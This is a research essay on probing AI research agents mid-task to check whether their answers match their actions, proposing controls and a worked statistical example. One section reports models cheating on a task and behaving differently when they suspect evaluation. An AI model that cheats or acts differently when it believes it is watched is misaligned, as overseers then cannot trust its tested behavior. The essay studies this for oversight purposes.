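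Copying the text of an agent's conversation doesn't copy the files it has edited or the programs it has started, which exist outside the conversation. A copy that only answers a question leaves them alone, but one that can still use tools might delete a file the original run needs. Some harnesses also remove parts of the text as the work goes on. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat format of the two models they studied keeps the agent's replies but drops its earlier reasoning.

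### Which of the human problems remain?

Pausing a pilot to ask questions can harm her performance because her intentions fade while she answers. An agent's text stays the same however long the pause lasts, so a copy probe doesn't impair the original agent's work when it resumes. (The next step can still vary because models usually choose their words partly at random, but the probabilities stay the same.) An in-place probe doesn't cause fading either, but it adds text between the last result and the next action, and that text can change the action.

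The questions also can't influence the original run, because it never receives them. An experimenter can ask one copy of the agent whether the labels in the training data might be wrong, and ask another copy from the same point in the run which direction it would take next. If a person were asked both questions, the first would influence their answer to the second.

The agent keeps all its information during the pause unless the experimenter deletes some, so the objection that SAGAT measures memory doesn't apply. A copy probe is more like a pause with the displays left on, and it has the same weakness. When the experimenter asks about the labels, the copy can go back to a warning in the training log that played no part in the agent's work, just as a crew asked for its airspeed can look at the indicator.

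The question may also prompt deliberation that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The answer then describes an agent that has stopped to think, while the original run continues without that deliberation. And a model's answers may draw on different tendencies from those that drive its actions. Neither problem harms the original run, but both can make the answer an unreliable description of it.

### Seven agents and a broken search tool

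*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used copy probes to compare agents' judgments with their actions. Seven agents answered questions that each required two facts. For each question, the agent had ten paragraphs to search and eight actions, including its final answer. In some runs the search tool never worked and returned only paragraphs from other questions. In others it recovered after one to three failures, broke down partway through or worked throughout. With this mix, neither giving up at once nor searching to the end was right in every run.

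At each step, the team copied the conversation and asked the copy to say, in one word, whether the last result had been "useful" or "useless" for answering the original question. For most runs in which the agents worked without help, the team asked these questions after the run, using the saved text. Researchers can't do this with a human operator, because they can't return her to an earlier state of mind.

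The agents recognized when a tool was failing. Six of the seven called its results useless 97 to 100% of the time; the team did not save most of the answers from the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5. An agent that called everything useless would do equally well on that measure, so the team also checked whether the agents recognized useful results. When a search first turned up one of the two paragraphs that mattered, four of the models called the result useful 77 to 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, called 89% of genuine results useless, so its answers carry little information.

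But most of the agents rarely acted on their judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions and nearly always searched until their actions ran out on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions, although it was right on 114 of them when the harness forced it to answer at that point. The exceptions were Search-R1, which answered 18% of such questions, and Claude Sonnet 5. Even Claude Sonnet 5 used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where its copies had given five "useless" replies in a row during a parallel run.

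Continuing to search might have been reasonable, because the basic instructions didn't mention the eight-action limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the team told the three smallest general-purpose models both facts, the models answered more often, but mostly with their last action. With a limit of 16 actions, they typically waited for the sixteenth. The team also gave four open models an explicit rule to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Two partly followed it, and two did not.

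### Did the question create the judgments?

The gap between judging and acting would be less surprising if agents assessed their search results only when asked. Zhang and colleagues could check this because agents often comment on a result in the reasoning they write before the next action. The team compared those comments with the copies' one-word replies at 160 decision points from each of the four open models. Where the agent had stated a judgment, the two agreed 87 to 96% of the time, compared with roughly two-thirds expected by chance.

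The table shows the agreement for each model. It also shows how often the agent went on to answer after a tool that never worked had returned five useless results in a row. These rates are broken down first by the copies' replies and then by the agent's unprompted comments.

| Agent | Agreement | Answered after five "useless" replies by copies | Answered after five "useless" comments of its own |
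|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 3 of 122 | 0 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1 of 282 | 1 of 266 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 1 of 292 | 1 of 287 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 19 of 284 | 16 of 252 |

The last column involves no questions, so the copy probe didn't produce the gap. The evidence is weakest for Qwen2.5-7B, which stated a clear judgment at only 99 of its 160 decision points. At the other 61, the question may have prompted an assessment the agent would not otherwise have made.

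The team also wanted to know whether accumulating useless results made an agent any more likely to stop. A simple count would be misleading, because an agent that always quits at the sixth step will appear to respond to a long run of failures. They therefore compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was judged useless) − P(answer, if the latest was judged useless but an earlier one useful)

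If an agent answers in 30% of the first kind of case and 10% of the second, Δ is 0.20. An agent that decides only by how long it has been working scores zero. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score could mean that an agent sensibly answers once it has found something useful, so the team then analyzed the two influences separately. In the three smallest models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points.

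When the harness itself removed the search tool after five "useless" replies, Δ necessarily rose, to between 0.33 and 0.40. Agents also got more questions right, which is more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success across the six kinds of run rose from 50% to 60%. Its copies' replies contained information that would have helped the agent if the agent had used it.

An agent that calls a search result useless may still plan to keep searching, just as a person might try different words. Another of the team's copy probes came closer to asking an agent what it would do next. It asked three models to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately, and to say which option they preferred. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of the 595 points where its own report favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

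That question may make the agent consider an option it had overlooked, which is to answer from what it already knows. But when the team told these two models at the start that they could do this, their behavior hardly changed. The mismatch is therefore more likely to reflect a difference between how the models answer questions and how they act than a failure to consider the option.

The findings held up on a fact-checking task and on 300 new questions, where the three smallest models answered after five useless results on at most 3% of the questions. They are less certain for the strongest current models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. This may mean the gap narrows as models improve, but the team tested Claude Sonnet 5 on only 100 questions.

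### Right answers, wrong actions

Mouseli and Moayedi compared an agent's answer with its action, both produced from the same saved text. The agents had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. The opening text listed the locked files. Occasionally, the agent received a message that a particular file's lock had changed, without its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

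The experimenters asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was currently locked and had it answer without reasoning first. They scored how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 for files whose lock hadn't changed since the text last stated it, but 0.28 for files whose lock had changed an odd number of times since then, because the model tended to report the outdated value. Everything the model needed was in the text, so hiding nothing during a pause rules out forgetting but doesn't ensure that the model uses the information it has.

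Even a correct answer did not guarantee a correct action. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the text had last described the file as locked, and the file hadn't changed since. When asked about such files, the model could describe them almost perfectly. The experimenters then put an accurate table of every lock directly before the command. The model still targeted a locked file in 32 of 101 attempts, compared with 3 of 52 after its own reasoning.

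An experiment on the models' internal activity gave a similar result. The experimenters took two versions of a history that differed in one lock and copied internal activity from one to the other, a few words at a time. The answer depended mostly on activity at the words of the question, while the action depended more on activity at the rest of the history. This is direct evidence that answering and acting can draw on different internal activity, although it comes from two fairly small models that were not reasoning at the time.

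Across whole runs, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about 23% of its attempts without reasoning and in about 2% with it. If an agent normally acts at once and the question makes it think, the copy may therefore choose better than the original will. Qwen3-8B's score on the changed locks rose from 0.28 to 0.77 after reasoning, so a one-word question can also record a mistake that an agent would have corrected before acting.

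More reasoning doesn't always improve an agent's decisions. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when the tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions if it reasoned at length before each step, compared with 11% if it didn't. When the tool would start working after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions with reasoning and 2% without. A probe that triggers this much reasoning could produce an answer that has little to do with the original run.

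### What the question does to the copy

Martorell and Bianchi looked at how a question changes the model that answers it. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and trained detectors to read wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from the models' internal activity. After every reply, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 in a copy of the conversation, so the original never contained the questions or the ratings.

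The ratings were only weakly related to the states before the question. Even among the cases with a significant positive relationship, the detector's reading before the question explained an average of only 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading after the question. The typical correlation between readings was 0.50 from one ordinary reply to the next, but 0.12 from the moment after a rating question to the next ordinary reply.

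Part of this shift is unsurprising, since any new message changes a model's internal activity. More seriously, the rating mainly reflected the state after the question, when the experimenter wanted to know about the state before it. The ratings also weren't very specific. A rating matched the detector for its own state better than the detectors for the other three states in only 9 of 32 comparisons. None of the models was larger than 27 billion parameters, and none could reason before giving a rating.

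These results are a reason to distrust questions such as "How confident are you in this direction, from 0 to 9?", but less of a reason to distrust questions about the task. An experimenter can check whether a search result was useful, but can't check a model's rating of its own interest in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also found that the copies' replies mostly agreed with what the agents wrote unprompted.

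An agent paused at the same point can state a different belief depending on how the question is worded. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Language models playing a pediatrician, a neurologist and other specialists saw the child in turn and shared a medical record. Between appointments, the experimenters paused the simulation and questioned the doctors outside the recorded conversation. Specialists disagree about whether infections can cause such symptoms, so the models had a disputed question to form beliefs about.

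When asked to choose between skeptical, neutral and believing, the pediatrician was skeptical after the third appointment and neutral after the fifteenth. When asked to list likely diagnoses first, the pediatrician already named an abrupt-onset syndrome after the third appointment, and named the disputed infection-related one after the fifteenth. Only the format of the question differed. Moore and colleagues attribute the change to the word "diagnoses", which seems to have overridden a pediatrician's cautious manner.

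The pediatrician's two answers came from the same history combined with different questions, so it would be a mistake to ask which one was the real belief. We also can't tell from the simulation alone which answer better predicts what the model would do for the child. The example shows that format can matter a great deal, but a single invented case can't show how often it does.

### Reading the next action without asking

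Experimenters can also pause an agent and, without asking a question or adding anything else to the text, compute how likely it is to write each of several commands next. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a command has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model would write it 36% of the time.

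Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, used this method to test whether an agent learns from an error message. Each test paused the agent just before a tool call. Gumaan took a command that would fail there and calculated its probability before the attempt and again after the command and its error had been added to the text. The probability rose in all six models, though one would expect it to fall. When Gumaan compared only four candidate commands, the failed command's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

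To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with an acknowledgment that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the increase remained, and the presence of the command accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the command didn't help. Replacing the exact command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones probably copy less indiscriminately.

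Scoring measures the action itself, so it avoids both the extra deliberation and the difference between answering and acting. It works better for short commands than for research directions, because the same direction can be worded in many ways, such as "check the labels" and "look for annotation errors", and adding up the probabilities of every wording is impractical. An agent that reasons before acting is harder still to score, because the probability of its next command depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

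### What an in-place probe leaves behind

Gumaan's result suggests that an in-place probe could change what the agent does next. If an agent replies that it would check the labels next, that reply stays in its context and may make it more likely to check them, even if it would otherwise have done something else. The reply would then look like a good prediction. Gumaan didn't test this, but people similarly become more likely to do something after being asked whether they will.

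Zhang and colleagues came close to testing it. In one condition, the harness wrote the agent's judgment of the last result and a running count of useless results into its conversation. It then prompted the agent to weigh further searching against answering from what it already knew, state a decision and act on it. This goes beyond an in-place probe, which wouldn't tell the agent to make a decision or act on it.

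The effect depended heavily on the model. With the added text, Qwen3-8B answered after one or two failed results 42% of the time, up from about 1% without it. Llama-3.1-8B's rate barely changed, rising from almost zero to 2%. The count also did not make the agents respond to the evidence, since Δ was still negative for all three models that received this text, at −0.24 to −0.14.

Much of the change in Qwen3-8B probably came from the suggestion that it could answer from memory. In a separate condition, the instructions gave that permission but the harness asked no questions, and the agent answered after one or two failures 30% of the time. The added text raised its success from 1% to 26% when the tool never recovered. When the tool recovered after three failures, success fell from 50% to 28%, because the agent often gave up too early. Such questions would therefore have misled anyone studying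 the agent's normal judgment, because they changed how it behaved.

An answer that stays in the agent's context can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with notes the agent had written earlier, such as a correct remark that a file was unlocked, and then added a message that the file's lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it wrongly moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in context, compared with 10 of 75 without them. Reasoning before acting reduced the errors with notes from 31 to 21. If an agent has told an experimenter that the labels look fine, it may keep relying on that answer after new results cast doubt on the labels.

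### Does the agent know that somebody is testing it?

Endsley's fighter pilots knew on some missions that a stop might come, and she checked whether expecting one changed how they flew. A copy probe leaves no trace of the question in the original run, so it gives the agent there no reason to expect one. But the agent may suspect a test for other reasons, such as a task that looks artificial. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often remark that they seem to be in an evaluation and speculate about what it is testing.

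An agent can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. For a probe, the suspicion matters only if it changes the agent's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Giving it a false purpose shifted its performance in the opposite direction from giving it the correct one.

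The difference resembles the one between the threat of a stop and cueing. The threat of a stop had no significant effect on Endsley's pilots, but a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out modest effects, in pilots or in agents.

A newer model gave a different result in a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the experiment added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line, the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. The line also hints at what the test is about, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and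 Arnesen.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked inside them for signs that suspicions of being tested influence what they do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no indication of how large the changes were or whether they made the model look safer or less safe.

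With a copy probe, the main concern is whether the answer is reliable, not whether the question disturbs the run. If an agent has spent hours working on a classifier and is suddenly asked about its plans, the copy has a new reason to suspect a test, while the original does not. If the copy then names the direction it expects an evaluator to approve of, its answer will poorly predict what the original does next. With an in-place probe, the suspicion stays in the conversation and can also affect the rest of the work.

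## How can a study check that questioning an AI research agent captures its normal judgment?

Suppose an agent has spent two days investigating why an image classifier has become less accurate. An experimenter stops it and asks which of three experiments it would run next: checking the labels of the newest training images, retraining the classifier with last month's image-processing code, or testing the classifier separately on photos from a new camera model. If the agent chooses retraining, the experimenter wants to know whether it would have made the same choice without being asked.

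A researcher can save the agent's state, restart it from there many times without questioning it, and count how often it runs each experiment next. She can then compare the agent's answers with those proportions, which are its normal judgment at that point.

### Asking about the project and asking about the next step

Experimenters can check the answers to factual queries about the project against logs and bills. Examples are "Which experiments have you already run?", "Which result varied most when you repeated it?" and "How much of the budget is left?" A direction query, such as "Which experiment will you run next?", asks for a preference and may have several defensible answers. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked ten people to choose between two possible next steps for various machine-learning projects. The participants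 chose the step recommended by the project's authors in only 61% of 95 choices.

A study needs both kinds of query because a poor choice can have different causes. Say the agent wants to retrain with the old code, although it did that yesterday and accuracy didn't recover. If it can't report yesterday's run, it has lost track of the project, and a better record of past work might help. If it describes the run correctly and still wants to repeat it, the problem is more likely to be how it weighs evidence. (Repeating the run could also be sensible if yesterday's result was noisy, so the experimenter should ask about that too.)

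*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) draws a similar distinction from agents' records, without questioning them. The agents searched for features inside a language model, and each search had a reference answer. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the reference about equally often, in 25 and 24 of 60 episodes, but they tended to fail differently. Opus 5 tested the reference and then chose something else in 27 episodes, compared with nine for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 came across the reference without testing it in 21 episodes, compared with five for Opus 5.

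The remaining budget is a particularly useful subject for a factual query. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each paper, an agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. Both runs ended with more than half of the money unspent, although the agents could check their spending at any time and the papers they wrote didn't meet their own standard for success. A factual query could have shown whether the agents didn't know how much was left or knew and didn't act on it.

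The experimenter has to decide whether the copy may use tools to answer, since tools would let it look up the budget. Without them, it can report only what is in its text, so a correct answer is better evidence that the agent had the figure available when it made its choice.

An agent that understands a project perfectly still won't always be able to tell which next step is best. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, cut off records of agents' work at points where two directions were open, and asked 14 models which was better. When a decisive fact was already in the record, the models were right 62% of the time on average. When only substantial further work could show which direction was better, they were right 21% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing under the scoring rule. Factual queries can help explain mistakes when the decisive fact was in the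 record, but not when only further work could have settled the question.

The experimenter should ask the direction query first, because asking which result was noisy may lead the copy to choose the experiment that would settle it. Putting each query to a separate copy would avoid this, but then she couldn't match a particular choice with a particular set of factual answers. A copy that has already chosen a direction may describe the facts in a way that supports its choice, so a few other copies should get only the factual queries as a check.

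### How to word the direction query

A question that lists three possible experiments gives the agent a cue, because an unquestioned agent has to think of experiments itself and might never think of one on the list. Asking "What will you run next?" avoids this, but someone then has to sort the answers by research direction. They should apply the same rules to the answers and to the experiments that unquestioned agents run, without knowing which agents were questioned.

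If the query does list the options, their order can affect the agent's choice. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps, each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, reversing the order changed the choice in 12.5 to 28.7% of pairs. With three options, the experimenter should use each of the six possible orders about equally often.

Trehan and Chopra asked which direction the project "should" pursue. That wording invites advice, and an agent might recommend checking the labels and then do something quicker. Asking what the agent "will" do is better for a study of its normal behavior. Other changes of wording can matter too. The team took the cases in which a model had preferred the alternative to the authors' direction regardless of which was presented first, and retested them with four variations of the prompt. On average, the models kept that preference in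 67 to 81% of cases. In most of the rest, their choice now depended on the order.

The copy's answer also has no consequences for it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that stated preferences often differ from behavior, in both people and language models. For *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers therefore made models perform the tasks they chose. The experimenter could similarly tell some of the copies that their answer will decide which experiment runs, and then run the one they choose. If those copies choose differently from the others, answers without consequences are a poor guide to the agent's normal judgment.

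### The control conditions

To restart the agent from the same point, the experimenter needs its files and running programs as well as its text. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a way of doing this to produce training data. Three runs start from one recorded state, one with the agent's most likely decision and two with randomly sampled alternatives. After that decision, the agent always takes its most likely action, which makes it easier to trace differences in outcome to the decision. A study of normal judgment should instead keep the agent's usual level of randomness throughout, because the experimenter wants to measure how its choices vary.

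The agent's next command is often too small to count as a direction. An agent that opens a log file could be about to do any of the three experiments. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, where they reconstructed researchers' decisions from the histories of their code. They classed 57% of the saved changes as irrelevant to the research, and one decision could take many changes to carry out. So each continuation should run until the agent starts an experiment or reaches a step limit, and runs that reach the limit should go in a separate category.

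The conditions below adapt the controls from human-factors research.

| Condition | What the agent receives | What it tests, compared with unquestioned runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unquestioned run | Nothing new | (Baseline) |
| Copy probe | The direction query, in a duplicate conversation | Whether answers match what the agent does |
| In-place probe | The direction query, which stays in its conversation with the answer | Whether asking changes what it does |
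| Warned run | A notice that questions may come, but no question | Whether expecting questions changes what it does |
| Irrelevant question | A question of similar length and format about something else, which also stays | Whether any interruption has the same effect |

A pause alone does nothing to an agent, so the only interruption is the added text. If an irrelevant question shifts the agent's choices as much as the direction query does, the query's content isn't the cause. But a sudden question about the populations of three cities may look more like a test to the agent than a question about the project would. Giving another group of runs a plain instruction to continue would help separate the effect of an odd question from the effect of any new message.

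*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that earlier messages keep influencing what the model does, so the experimenter should also follow the in-place runs beyond the next experiment.

Endsley told her pilots before a mission that a stop might come, so the equivalent warning belongs in the agent's opening instructions. A run that starts with different instructions will probably never reach the saved state, so the experimenter has to compare whole runs instead, for example by how many experiments of each type they include. Adding the warning at the saved state takes less compute, but it tests only a last-minute warning.

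Another control is to question new instances of the model that haven't done the work. In the classifier study, the experimenter could give them a half-page summary of the project and the three options. If their choices split the same way as the copies' choices, the copies' answers may reflect what the model generally favors rather than anything it learned in two days of work. An experiment with research agents suggests this control is worth adding. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers, proposed five small experiments for each and forecast whether each result would pass a set threshold. A new instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the proposals, forecast the same set of results. The agents that had done the reading and searching were not measurably more accurate.

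### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row shows the results of 40 continuations from the same saved state, each of which went on to one of the three experiments.

| | Labels | Old code | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestioned continuations | 28 | 8 | 4 |
| Copy-probe answers | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Continuations after an in-place probe | 18 | 18 | 4 |

Left alone, the agent usually checks the labels. When asked, its copies most often choose the old code. Total variation distance measures how far apart two such distributions are. It is half the sum of the differences between their proportions:

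½ × (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.20 − 0.50| + |0.10 − 0.10|) = 0.30

So 30% of the answers would have to change for the two rows to match. By chance alone, two batches of 40 unquestioned continuations from this state would be about 0.10 apart on average.

For a chi-square test of the whole gap, the expected counts in each row are 22, 14 and 4:

χ² = 2 × (6²/22 + 6²/14 + 0²/4) ≈ 8.4

A value this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.015), so the answers probably don't match the agent's behavior. The size of the mismatch is much less certain. The copies chose the labels 30 percentage points less often than the unquestioned agents did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 51 points.

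A single answer predicts a single run even less reliably, because the agent's choices vary from run to run. The chance that a randomly chosen answer matches a randomly chosen continuation is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 39%. Two unquestioned continuations would match 54% of the time, so researchers shouldn't expect answers to match continuations perfectly.

Comparing the unquestioned runs with the runs after an in-place probe tests whether asking changes behavior. The distance is 0.25 and chi-square is about 6.0 (p ≈ 0.049). This suggests that the question moved the agent from the labels toward the old code, but the evidence is borderline. With two planned tests, a cautious researcher would require p below 0.025 and run more continuations before drawing a conclusion.

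The copy-probe answers and the choices after an in-place probe differ by only 0.05. An agent questioned in place gets the same text as a copy, so its answers should split in about the same way. A researcher who used only in-place probes would therefore see answers and later behavior agree closely overall, and might conclude that the question had captured the agent's normal judgment. The researcher would need the unquestioned runs to see that the agent normally behaves differently.

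If the copies' answers had matched the unquestioned runs, 40 of each would have been too few to show that the two were equivalent. An equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points on the share choosing the labels would need about 360 of each for an 80% chance of showing this. Running that many may be practical, since an answer is short and an unquestioned run can end as soon as the agent has chosen an experiment.

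Reading the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for the reruns. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran reasoning models ten times on each problem to measure how often they gave the same answer. The team then had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 forecast that consistency from the text of a single run. They did worse than a much cheaper model that the team had trained for the purpose, so the text contained information that they missed in an ordinary reading.

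All 120 results in the example come from one moment in one project, so a real study needs many saved states. With the proportions in the example and only ten continuations per batch, two batches from the same state would be about 0.2 apart by chance, and averaging over many states wouldn't remove that gap. The experimenter can run two unquestioned batches at every state and check whether the answers differ more from one batch than the two batches differ from each other.

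The researcher should also settle the wording, the sorting rules and how she will combine states before seeing any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt wording, exclusions and methods of combining runs among the choices that researchers can adjust until the expected result appears.

### Choosing where to stop

The main set of stopping points should be random, as in SAGAT. With copy probes, the experimenter can save the agent's state at every step and pick the stopping points at random after the run, so the agent has no schedule to predict.

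Many randomly timed stops will fall in the middle of an experiment, where the next step is obvious. Suppose 80% do, and the agent's answers and behavior are 0.02 apart at those stops but 0.30 apart at the other 20%. The average gap is then about 0.08, which looks reassuring even though the answers are unreliable whenever the agent has a real choice to make. The study should therefore also stop the agent at certain events, such as when an experiment's results arrive, and report those stops separately. A program should be able to apply the timing rule without knowing how the run turned out.

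Choosing moments with hindsight can change the result substantially. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test using 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had set off on a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says the detours don't allow a like-for-like comparison with human judgment, and neither figure describes a typical moment.

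### Normal judgment and good judgment

If the copies' answers had matched the unquestioned runs, the experimenter would know that asking the agent can show what it is likely to do next. She still wouldn't know whether checking the labels was a good idea.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their most ambitious research targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results after reviewing them. If a copy of one of these agents had said on the second day that it would carry on as before, its answer would have been accurate even though the plan was bad.

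Questioning can also make an agent's judgment look better than it normally is. Suppose the old code in the worked example would have revealed the fault. Half of the questioned copies chose it, but only a fifth of the unquestioned agents did. A study that scored only the answers would therefore credit the agent with judgment it seldom uses. Such answers could still be useful as advice. Pan and colleagues trained a model to choose better directions and gave its recommendations to an agent working on 41 software tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%.

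The quality of a research direction depends on what happens when somebody follows it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments on eight machine-learning problems while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. It compared the computing time models and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This method measures the quality of the choices a model makes while working, without asking it about its plans.

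Testing every direction this way takes a lot of resources. Replaying past research takes fewer. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), for example, a model makes up to 20 selections from experiments that have already been run and receives their recorded results. However, the model can't choose an experiment that nobody ran.

Agreement with human researchers is a separate standard. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with the work that research communities later published. The agents shared many of the communities' broad directions but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches. However, human choices aren't always good. In the projects that Gong and colleagues analyzed, researchers later abandoned or replaced almost a quarter of their decisions.

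### Has anyone run these controls?

None of the closest studies from 2025 and 2026 uses this set of controls. Pan and colleagues use the most similar procedure, stopping a recorded project and asking which direction to take. But they score answers by which direction turned out better, and on the research tasks, older models had done the original work. Their results therefore can't show whether an agent's answer matches what that agent would have done.

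Kanke asked each agent to rank the five experiments it had proposed for a project of its own. In 38% of cases, the agent's first choice was the one that other models later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, the agents knew that all five experiments would run whatever they answered. Each agent also worked on each paper only once under a given setup, so the study did not measure how much its choices would vary between runs.

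In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a model sees the results so far and picks which of several new candidates to run next, so its choice does have consequences. But the system works by asking the model to choose, so there is no behavior without questioning to compare with. Zhang and colleagues compared copies' answers with agents' actions, but they asked about search results rather than research directions.

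Researchers usually share transcripts rather than complete saved states. Pan and colleagues, for example, took their research runs from a public collection of transcripts. A team can use a transcript to question a copy of the agent, but not to continue the run. To compare the agent's answers with what it does when it isn't questioned, the team has to save the complete state while the agent is working.
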